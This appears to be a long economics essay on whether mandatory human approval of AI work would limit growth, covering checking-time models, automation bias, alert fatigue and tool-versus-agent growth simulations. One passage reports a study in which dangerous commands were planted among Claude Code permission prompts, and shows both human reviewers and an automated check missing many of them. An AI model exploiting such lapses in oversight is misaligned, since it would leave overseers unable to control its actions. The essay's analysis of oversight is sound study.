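A longer check catches more errors but leaves time for fewer decisions. Suppose each piece of AI work is worth $100, 5 percent of pieces contain an error, and each error that gets through costs $5,000. The approver takes one minute to open and sign a case. A further t minutes of checking miss a share e^(−t/4) of the errors, so four minutes catch 63 percent and eight catch 86 percent. AI corrects the errors that the approver catches at no cost. The net value of an hour of the approver's time is then

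60·(100 − 250·e^(−t/4))/(1 + t),

where $250 is the expected loss on a case that nobody checks. Signing without checking loses $150 a case. Checking for 20 minutes lets almost nothing through, but the approver finishes fewer than three cases an hour, worth $281. The best time is about 8.5 minutes, which brings in $443 an hour. The table shows how the answer changes as the AI becomes more reliable.

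| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Errors caught | Cases approved per hour | Errors that get through in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 minutes | 88% | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3% | 5.5 minutes | 75% | 9 | 3 |
| 2% | 2.5 minutes | 47% | 17 | 7 |
| 1% | None | 0% | 60 | 24 |
| 0.1% | None | 0% | 60 | 2.4 |

When the AI's error rate is below 1.6 percent, the firm makes more money if the approver signs everything without checking. At 1 percent, the first minute spent checking a case saves about $11, while a minute spent signing another case earns $50. But with no checking at that rate, 16 times as many errors get through each week as when the AI made errors five times as often and the approver checked its work.

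Rubber-stamping would also look like economic growth. If approvers cut their time per case from 9.5 minutes to one minute over ten years, output per approver would grow 25 percent a year. That growth would stop once they had no checking left to cut.

Faster AI shortens checks too. If AI delivered only three cases an hour, the approver could spend 19 minutes checking each one without holding anything up. When more work is waiting, every minute spent on a case delays the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this with a similar catch curve. If θ is the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time, K the loss from an error, π the perceived risk of one and κ the speed at which checking finds errors, the best checking time is

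ln(κ·K·π/θ)/κ.

With κ at one-quarter, as in the example, either a tenfold rise in the cost of the reviewer's time or a fall in the perceived risk to a tenth of its level shortens the check by about nine minutes.

The results depend on the catch curve's assumption that the first minutes of checking find the most errors. If a partial check found nothing, approvers would do best to check a case either fully or not at all. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the assumption on an AI reviewer looking for planted errors in AI drafts. The reviewer caught 32 percent of the errors with one lookup, 48 percent with three and 100 percent with nine, so the first lookup found more than later ones did on average. Nobody has shown that people's catch curves have the same shape.

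The checking time that is best for the firm may also be too short for society. If an error costs other people $45,000 on top of the firm's $5,000, the best time for society at a 1 percent error rate is about 12 minutes, and the approver would handle 4.5 cases an hour instead of 60.

### Why rare errors are harder to spot

Rare errors also make approvers doubt their own suspicions. Suppose an approver suspects 90 percent of faulty cases and 5 percent of sound ones. When 5 percent of cases are faulty, about half of those suspicions are right. When 0.1 percent are faulty, only one in 57 is right, and each false alarm wastes time and annoys a colleague. An approver who learns from this will raise fewer objections and miss more of the real errors.

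Researchers suspect that something similar happens in breast screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that if AI sorts mammograms by risk, radiologists will read lists with more cancers than usual, which may unconsciously change how readily they call an image abnormal. If so, a list with hardly any cancers could make them less alert.

### Wrong advice in medical imaging

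Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

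The size of these drops probably doesn't carry over to hospitals, where a real AI should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. Other experiments find smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced the accuracy of student radiographers by 9.6 percent and of qualified ones by 4.3 percent, though AI feedback helped both groups overall. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 23 percent of scans unremarkable, down from 63 percent, while the most experienced readers didn't change their ratings.

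Experienced approvers seem less prone to rubber-stamping, so a shortage of them would make it more common. But people don't always act on the right answer, even when they know it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists classified some breast images correctly even though the AI's risk estimate was wrong. In 19 percent of those cases, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI.

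### Too many alerts and too many prompts

Firms could have software warn approvers about risky cases, as hospitals have long done with prescriptions. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly, the computer shows an alert, which the doctor can accept or override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts.

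Clinicians may be right to override most alerts. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 overrides by the primary care providers who overrode alerts most often and judged 68 percent appropriate. The rest left patients at greater risk of problems such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

A doctor who overrides a drug interaction alert may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92 percent of about 7,100 alerts. In 60 percent of the overrides, they said they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as the alert recommended. The hospital would have to follow up each patient to know whether they did.

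Users of Claude Code, an AI coding agent, approve nearly all of its permission prompts, and most of the commands are probably safe. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

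Many users have stopped reviewing commands. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete files.

The company's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Requiring a person's approval as well would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

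Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment where a dangerous command could not harm them. Developers might be more careful with their own code. Still, the decline over a session fits the drug-alert evidence. People also refuse far more often when a request is worth thinking about, as Claude Code's users do with the agent's plans. Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This suggests that approval of plans and results would be less likely to become a rubber stamp than approval of each action.

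### The Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups based on 24 pieces of information. The group determined what help they could apply for, and the roughly 30 percent in the lowest group were offered little in practice. Staff could change the computer's choice, but early statistics showed they did so in just under 1 case in 100, as Jedrzej Niklas reports in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most lacked time to consider each case and feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. The European Data Protection Supervisor adds that some local managers discouraged or banned changes.

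Staff accepted the computer's score 99 percent of the time, but not because they always agreed with it. In a government evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called the scoring useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. The clerks' power to reject scores had done little to correct the system, which the government decided to abolish after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the rules for the data it used should have been in an act of parliament.

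### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks cases like this are typical. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, as the policies require. He also argued that the policies themselves cause harm. An agency can adopt a flawed system because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame that person.

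Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

One reply is that overseers often fail because of their working conditions. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all affected how staff supervised it, and criticised earlier research for focusing on the limits of human thinking. On that view, clerks with more time and supportive managers would have refused more often. The EDPS also thinks good conditions can make oversight work, but agrees with Green that oversight can't make up for a bad system.

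The imaging experiments support Green, because radiologists followed bad advice even though no supervisor pressed them to. But the most experienced readers of brain scans resisted it, so people's limits aren't fixed. Better conditions for reviewers also reduce output. A job centre that gave clerks half an hour for each case would lose much of the saving the scoring system was meant to bring.

Green's argument is a serious objection to an approval rule for the whole economy. Governments might let firms use AI for tasks it does badly because they assume people will catch the errors. They could avoid that by testing the AI and the approvers together before allowing firms to use it.

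### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent. Firms can't avoid the article by having an employee sign off whatever the computer decides. EU guidelines bar them from "fabricating human involvement" and require oversight to be more than "a token gesture", according to the Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The authority's final guidance requires the person reviewing a decision to consider all relevant factors beyond what the algorithm produced, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands*.

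In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and noted that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. By the same reasoning, the scoring system in Poland, rather than the clerks, probably made most of the decisions. The court looked at how far people follow a score, so the share of AI proposals that a firm's reviewers reject can be evidence of whether their approvals are real.

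Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and medical devices. Developers must design them so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse their output and stop them. For most of these systems, people must be able to intervene but don't have to approve every decision. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article sets no minimum checking time. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) argues that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act adequately addresses the quality of oversight or how overseers fit into an organisation.

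These duties do not apply yet. An EU law that came into force in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review.

### What it costs to make approval real

The $100 cases can also show what each remedy would cost. Suppose the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, so approvers left to themselves would sign everything. These figures come from the same catch curve.

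| Arrangement | Cases per hour of approver time | Errors caught | Does a person decide every case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver signs without checking | 60 | 0% | Only on paper |
| Tiers by risk: 10 minutes of checking for the riskiest tenth, a signature for the rest | 30 | 73% | Only the riskiest tenth |
| Random sampling: 10 minutes of checking for 5% of cases, no approval for the rest | 109 | 5% | No |
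| Planted errors in 1 case in 50 | 9 | 75% | Yes |
| Caseload limit of six an hour | 6 | 89% | Yes, if the approver uses the time |

Sorting cases into tiers by risk offers the best trade-off, but only if the risky cases can be identified. The table is based on the assumption that the riskiest tenth of cases contains 80 percent of the errors. Checking every case for the same length of time would catch as many errors only if throughput fell from 30 cases an hour to fewer than ten. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in SNAP, the American food-aid programme. Reviewing cases by risk alone cost about 2.8 times as much as combining that review with errors flagged by AI, assuming that an ordinary check fixed the errors in its category 80 percent of the time. With risk tiers, however, errors in the low-risk tier get through, and a person approves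 those cases in name only.

Random sampling takes the least human time because nobody has to look at the other 95 percent of cases. It catches few errors directly, but it lets a firm measure the error rate and stop a system that is getting worse. Under any of the other arrangements, a second person can also recheck a sample of approved cases. Spending ten minutes on each of 2 percent of cases would add an average of 12 seconds of human time per case.

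A firm can plant errors in the approval queue and record who misses them, as Anthropic did. The planted cases take up only 2 percent of the approver's time, and most of the cost comes from the extra checking they prompt. If the approver's penalty for missing a planted error equals the firm's loss from missing a real one, errors appear about three times as common, and checking each case for five and a half minutes becomes worthwhile. Planted errors also show how many real ones approvers are likely to miss, which a refusal rate can't. They work only while approvers can't tell them from real cases, and they test only for mistakes the firm has thought of.

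A caseload limit sets how much time an approver has for each decision. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners who get fewer hours for each application search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. But extra time doesn't guarantee attention, so a firm would probably also need to plant errors to test whether approvers catch them. The limit would also have to rise as better tools made careful checks quicker. Otherwise, output per approver could grow only through larger or more valuable decisions.

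## Would experiments, capital or energy limit growth anyway?

Careful approval slows an economy only if the economy has enough of everything else. Suppose people have time to approve 200 units of output a year, but the factories can make only 120. The economy then makes 120 units with or without an approval rule. If the factories expand until they can make 300, the rule limits output to 200, a third less than the economy could make without it.

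In a real economy inputs can partly replace each other, so the approval rule lowers output a little from the start. If approval takes 5 percent of costs and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the weak-link formula implies that unlimited approval would raise today's output by about 5 percent. If people approved no more than they do now, unlimited approval would raise output by about half once every other input had grown tenfold, and sixfold once they had grown a hundredfold.

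How soon an approval rule becomes expensive therefore depends on how fast the economy can add machines, run experiments and generate electricity.

### What 30 percent growth would require people to invest

With s again the share of output, Y, that society invests and δ the share of capital, K, that wears out each year,

growth of capital = s·Y/K − δ = s/v − δ,

where v is the capital-output ratio, the value of the machines, buildings and software behind each dollar of yearly output. As long as v stays the same, output grows at this rate too. With 20 percent of output invested, a ratio of 2.5 and 5 percent of capital wearing out, growth is 8 − 5, or 3 percent a year.

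At the same ratio, 30 percent growth would require investing 0.35 × 2.5, or 87.5 percent, of output. Consumption would fall from 80 percent of output to 12.5 percent, and even with the economy growing 30 percent a year, consumption would take seven years to return to its previous level. The table shows how growth changes if capital becomes more productive.

| Share of output invested | Growth with $2.50 of capital per dollar of output | Growth with $1.00 | Growth with $0.50 |
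|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 15% | 35% |
| 35% | 9% | 30% | 65% |
| 50% | 15% | 45% | 95% |
| 87.5% | 30% | 83% | 170% |

If people keep investing 20 percent of output, each dollar of capital has to produce $1.75 a year for the economy to grow 30 percent, compared with 40 cents now. AI could supply part of that increase without any new buildings. A factory that works a single 40-hour shift uses its equipment for less than a quarter of the week, so robots could raise its output about fourfold by working around the clock. But houses, a large part of the capital stock, can't gain this way, and many factories already run several shifts. Computers also wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings. If 20 percent of capital wore out each year, capital that produced $1.75 per dollar would give growth of 15 percent instead of 30.

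### Robots that build robots

Some researchers expect capital to become productive enough for an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more automated factories and output doubles every year or two. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates the fastest rate at which US industries could expand if they reinvested everything they made and no longer needed human workers. He uses a method devised by John von Neumann and the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others.

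Assuming no new technology, Binder finds that physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Robots and computer chips are a small part of the total, so the rate would barely change if they cost ten times as much. He expects robots to pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock would do so in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

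People would also have to accept investing a large share of output. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year, an economy that doubles in a year by reinvesting everything produces about $1.05 of output a year per dollar of capital. By the simple formula, reinvesting half of output would give growth of 48 percent, close to the 20-month doubling time that Binder calculates for that case. Reinvesting a fifth, as people do now, would give only about 16 percent. Explosive growth would require investing about a third. China has invested more than that for decades, and Binder thinks competition would push countries and companies to reinvest most of their output.

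His figures measure physical output, and he doesn't convert them into GDP. The difference matters because of the Baumol effect. Farming, mining, construction and manufacturing make up less than a fifth of the American economy. If their output became unlimited and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by only about 10 percent, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. GDP would grow explosively only if AI also did most of the work in services.

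Growth would also start slowly. In Binder's simulation of the transition, overall production takes several years to double, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors competed for machinery and construction workers.

Denain and Rivière (2026) look at those early years in detail in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though a Western car plant can be converted in six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb.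 The entire world supply of the scarcest types would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Even 10 million robots working around the clock would supply only as many hours as about 42 million full-time workers, roughly 1 percent of the world's workforce. Production also took time to expand in past emergencies. Sudden wartime demand typically made the ratio of one year's output to the previous year's 1.4 to 2.2 times as large, and the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry during the Second World War.

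They assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots, the process Binder relies on. Their forecast therefore describes the first few years, and his describes what might follow. On either account, for several years a shortage of machines would limit physical production more than the need for approval. A factory makes the same product thousands of times, so one person's approval of the design and production line covers years of output.

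Binder also considers the case where a few tasks can't be automated. If people must still do one task in 20, he argues, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers, because people can move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. With output doubling every 20 months, that would take about seven years, and he expects AI to have taken over the last tasks by then. If people had to approve every decision, AI couldn't take over approval, so approval would start to limit growth at about the time that machines stopped being scarce.

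### Experiments that take years

Some work has to wait for physical processes. Suppose a drug company needs six years to test a new drug in people, plus two weeks for humans to approve the trial design, the decisions to continue and the final results. Approval takes up 0.6 percent of the total time. If AI made all those decisions instantly, patients would get the drug two weeks sooner.

Six years is a realistic or even low figure for human trials. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives averages of 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5 years for the three phases, after 5.5 years of laboratory and animal work. Trials have probably become longer since. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs took about 10.5 years from the start of human trials to approval in 2011–2020, with 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years for the three phases and 1.3 for the regulatory process.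 *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* found a median of 7.9 years for a group of biologics, which are drugs made from living cells, but it covered only nine companies.

The regulator's 1.3 years also count as human approval, so the two weeks in the example understate how long approval takes. If regulators decided instantly, the 10.5 years would fall by 12 percent, to 9.2. Under an approval rule, AI could probably save part of that time by checking data and drafting reports for the officials who decide.

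Approvers also affect how long experiments last, because they choose what evidence to accept. Accelerated approval lets American regulators rely on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and drugs that receive it complete their trials about three years sooner. These drugs treat serious diseases and may differ in other ways, so the rule may not explain all of the time saved. Still, regulators can save far more time by accepting less evidence than by reviewing it faster.

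When projects don't depend on each other, long trials delay growth more than they reduce it. If companies started trials of ten times as many promising drugs this year, up to ten times as many could reach patients a decade later, though the trials would need ten times as many volunteers and hospital staff.

The delay slows growth more when each experiment builds on the last. If each generation of a product takes 10.5 years to test, it has to be about 16 times as good as the one before for the product to improve 30 percent a year. A software team that releases a new version every two weeks can match that rate if each version is about 1 percent better. But software tests may run in ten minutes, and if a person then spends ten minutes on approval, approval takes half of the total time.

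### The marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that we think about such limits by asking how much output extra intelligence would add, as economists do for one more worker or machine. Extra intelligence adds little when something else is scarce, just as an air force gains nothing from more pilots if it has run out of planes. Amodei's air force comparison also appears in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024).

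*Machines of Loving Grace* lists five factors that could limit progress, which the online simulator *Marginal Returns to Intelligence* summarises. Experiments take time, some questions need data that nobody has yet, some systems are too complex to predict, people may resist or have to stay involved, and the laws of physics set hard limits. An approval rule is one of the limits that come from people, and it can slow a field down much only if the other four leave room for faster progress.

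Amodei expects very capable AI to add a lot despite physical and social limits, though not to transform the world at once. He thinks it will speed up biological discovery at least tenfold and bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, according to quotations collected by AI for Less Suffering. This is his judgement, and he runs a company that sells AI. He wants AI to do every part of a biologist's job, including directing laboratory work, whereas under an approval rule people would have to agree to its plans.

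He also expects AI to help improve AI less than many people imagine, because intelligence has diminishing returns there too. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader objected that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best people for five to ten years. Smarter systems might avoid some experiments, for example by simulating a drug's effects. But no simulation is yet good enough to replace a trial, and regulators would have to decide when to trust one.

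### Can research labour replace computing power?

AI research also depends on experiments, though these run on computers. Companies can copy AI researchers freely but have limited chips for testing ideas, so chips may limit AI progress long before approval does. Whether they do depends partly on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which is disputed. If it is above one, enough AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully.

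Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so if it can easily replace researchers, the companies should have bought much more of it per employee.

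Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power at 2.58, which suggests that AI companies can readily substitute one for the other. But training runs for the largest models also grew, and researchers may need experiments close to that size. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate using the number of such experiments a company could run instead of its total computing power. Each of these experiments had become more expensive, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

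The two results point in opposite directions even though they come from the same 27 yearly observations, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu knew the split between research and training costs only for OpenAI in 2024, and they assumed the same split for every company and year. That assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it keeps the number of large experiments constant.

Whitfill and Wu show that once AI can do all the research, progress can accelerate without new chips if the elasticity is above one, because better algorithms can supply more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. If the elasticity is below one, progress accelerates only if φ in the idea equation is above one. A fixed number of human researchers could then have set off the same acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

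Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a shortage of chips would probably not stop AI progress from accelerating until a late stage. One estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.7, which, if applied to AI research, implies that an unlimited number of superhuman researchers would make AI progress only about six times as fast. Davidson thinks this is implausibly low, because such researchers could improve every part of the software, design better tests, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. He thinks the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, and at 0.83 progress could reach at most 32 times today's speed.

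He also replies to the claim that only large experiments count. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's condition then becomes easier to meet, since labour and experiments both multiply as algorithms improve. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If only experiments near that size mattered, AI progress should have slowed, but it did not appear to.

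That last argument is weaker if progress depended on the growing training runs themselves. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured improvement may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scale. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) reports that about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than the equivalent of eight H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) to develop. Researchers in the industry say, though, that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

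Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, take an elasticity of one as a middle case. They estimate that computing makes up about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending, so more AI labour with the same chips counts for only a third as much as more of both. This cuts their estimates of the returns to research by a factor of three, to below 1, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last. They propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets, but doubt that these would fully resolve the question.

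Newer evidence hasn't settled whether experiments would limit growth. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well Anthropic's Opus 5.0 model chooses and interprets machine learning experiments. The model got more out of the same amount of experimental computing when it spent longer reasoning. Its most elaborate setting was 1.38 times as efficient as the next one down and cost 53 percent more in total, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that the answer depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, which is still unclear.

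If chips do not limit growth, the need for human approval probably does. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) leaves experiments out of his model and finds that AI progress accelerates by itself only if AI becomes cheaper to run and the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks, both quickly enough. With recent data, both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations, and the first was usually harder to meet. An approval rule would eventually violate the second, because some tasks would always be left to people.

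Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Recently, each point has made it about 9 percent more productive, and that figure appears to be rising.

The delay that approval would add to AI research also depends on the size of the experiment. Waiting an hour for a person's approval would add little to a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks. But an AI system that tries hundreds of small ideas a day would need a person to approve each one, or the whole batch as a single plan.

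### Electricity and chips

AI workers need chips and the power to run them. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's consumption, and would use about 945 by 2030. Their electricity use would therefore grow by about 15 percent a year, well short of 30 percent.

A rough calculation shows when electricity would limit growth more than human approval does. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, the figure Erdil and Besiroglu assumed for a human brain. It draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At one chip per worker, a billion AI workers would need 1,400 gigawatts, about 40 percent of the world's average electricity supply and 30 times what all data centres used in 2024.

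Suppose that managers are 7 percent of the world's 3.6 billion workers, as they are of American employees, and that each spends a 40-hour week approving AI work at six minutes an item. If each AI worker produces one item an hour around the clock, the managers can keep up with 600 million AI workers. These AI workers would need about 840 gigawatts, 18 times the data-centre total. On these assumptions, even under action approval, the world would run short of electricity and chips well before its managers ran short of time.

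Three things could reverse the order. First, AI may need far less computing than a brain for many tasks, as it already does when it writes code. Second, AI is becoming more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If the computing needed to run AI fell at the same pace, the 840 gigawatts would shrink to today's data-centre total in about three years. Third, most managers are not qualified to approve most kinds of work, so one industry can run short of approvers even if the world has plenty. The company that He and colleagues studied already had too few reviewers for its code.

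Electricity would probably also hold back an industrial explosion. Binder estimates that generation would double in about four years and again in the next two. Four years of 30 percent growth would multiply output by 2.9, so each unit of output would have to use about 30 percent less electricity. His calculation suggests that raw materials are a smaller obstacle, since mining is only about 1 percent of output and even large cost increases would barely slow growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown several-fold. If the economy replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs, it would double in closer to two years than one.

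### Where approval would bind first

An approval rule would most slow work that people can do entirely on computers. The table compares approval time with the time for everything else, and shows what happens if AI speeds up everything except approval. It uses the six-year example for the drug and a nine-month build for the factory, as in a fast Chinese project. The approval times are assumptions.

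| Activity | Time for all other steps | Time for approval | Approval's share of the total | Share if other steps become 10 times as fast | Share if they become 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding an insurance claim | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Changing a program | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Testing a machine part in simulation | 8 hours | 1 hour | 11% | 56% | 93% |
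| Building a factory | 9 months | 2 weeks | 5% | 34% | 84% |
| Testing a new drug in people | 6 years | 2 weeks | 0.6% | 6% | 39% |

In the first two rows, approval already takes at least half of the total time, so faster AI would hardly help. Firms there have the strongest reason to let one approval cover many claims or changes, or to skip approval. Building and drug testing could speed up a great deal before approval mattered much. If trials were ten times as fast, a new drug would take eight months, including only two weeks for approval.

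These shares are for a single project. If a company ran 1,000 drug programmes at once, approval would still take 0.6 percent of each programme's time, but the company would need 2,000 weeks of experts' time, or about 40 people working for a year. Far more staff would be needed to treat and monitor the patients, so approval would still not be the main limit. Approval would take a larger share of the time if AI could predict a trial's result reliably enough to replace it. The work would then take days, and regulators would have to decide how far to trust a prediction without having seen a patient take the drug.

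## How much output would a tool AI economy forgo?

The output lost by keeping AI a tool depends on how fast the economy would have grown with autonomous AI. An approval rule gives up little output if autonomous AI would have added little, but if autonomous AI would have set off explosive growth, the rule prevents nearly all of it. Published forecasts range from one case to the other.

Sytsma simulated the same advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 twice, once with AI as a tool and once with AI as an autonomous worker, and compared the results.

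### Two versions of one economy

In his Tool World, output is

Y = K^α·(A·L)^(1−α),

and in his Agent World it is

Y = K^α·[A·(L + ω·N)]^(1−α).

K is physical capital, α is its share of income (0.35), A is technology, L is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. An agent that never stops works about four times as many hours as a person, and the upper limit of 10 also allows for it being about twice as productive per hour.

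AI doesn't appear in the Tool World equation at all. Tools raise output only by helping researchers improve A. New technology arrives at the rate λ·R·A^φ, where R is research effort and φ is 0.45, the optimistic value for how hard ideas are to find. In Tool World,

R = (1 + ψ)·H,

where H is the number of human researchers and ψ, between 0.1 and 0.9, is the boost that tools give each of them. Researchers start at 0.5 percent of the workforce, and their share grows 1.8 percent a year in both worlds. In Agent World, AI researchers are added to the human ones, and each is worth between 1 and 20 people.

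In Sytsma's model, the number of agents depends on spending on computers. Society invests between 0.3 and 10 percent of output in chips and data centres, and the price of computing falls 15 percent a year. The number of agents that a given amount of computing can support is highly uncertain, so Sytsma lets it vary a thousandfold. From some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help make more agents, and their number then grows faster as computing gets cheaper.

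He ran this model 1,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain values at random from their ranges.

| | Average yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

In the RAND report's table of results, the agent economy is on average 3.55 times as large as the tool economy by 2045. Elsewhere the report gives the ratio as three times or nearly four times.

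### What the average hides

A typical run gives a much smaller gap. If the tool economy grows 2.0 percent a year and the agent economy grows 4.6 percent, the agent economy is only about 1.65 times as large after 20 years. The average growth rates, 2.0 and 5.8 percent, give a ratio of only 2.1. The headline figure is larger because growth compounds, so a few runs with extremely fast growth dominate the average of final outputs. For example, if the agent economy were 1.65 times as large in 95 percent of runs and 40 times as large in the other 5 percent, the average would be about 3.6.

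Sytsma reports that in some runs the agent economy ends up several orders of magnitude larger than the tool economy. In 2 percent of runs the tool economy grows faster, but only by about 0.1 percentage points a year, because agents in those runs are scarce and little better than people.

A tool economy would forgo about 40 percent of the output it could have had in 2045, judged by the median run, or about 72 percent, judged by the average. The size of the gap depends most on how many agents computers can support, followed by how much society invests in computing and how good agents are at research. Nobody has measured the first of these, and Sytsma calls his range for it highly speculative.

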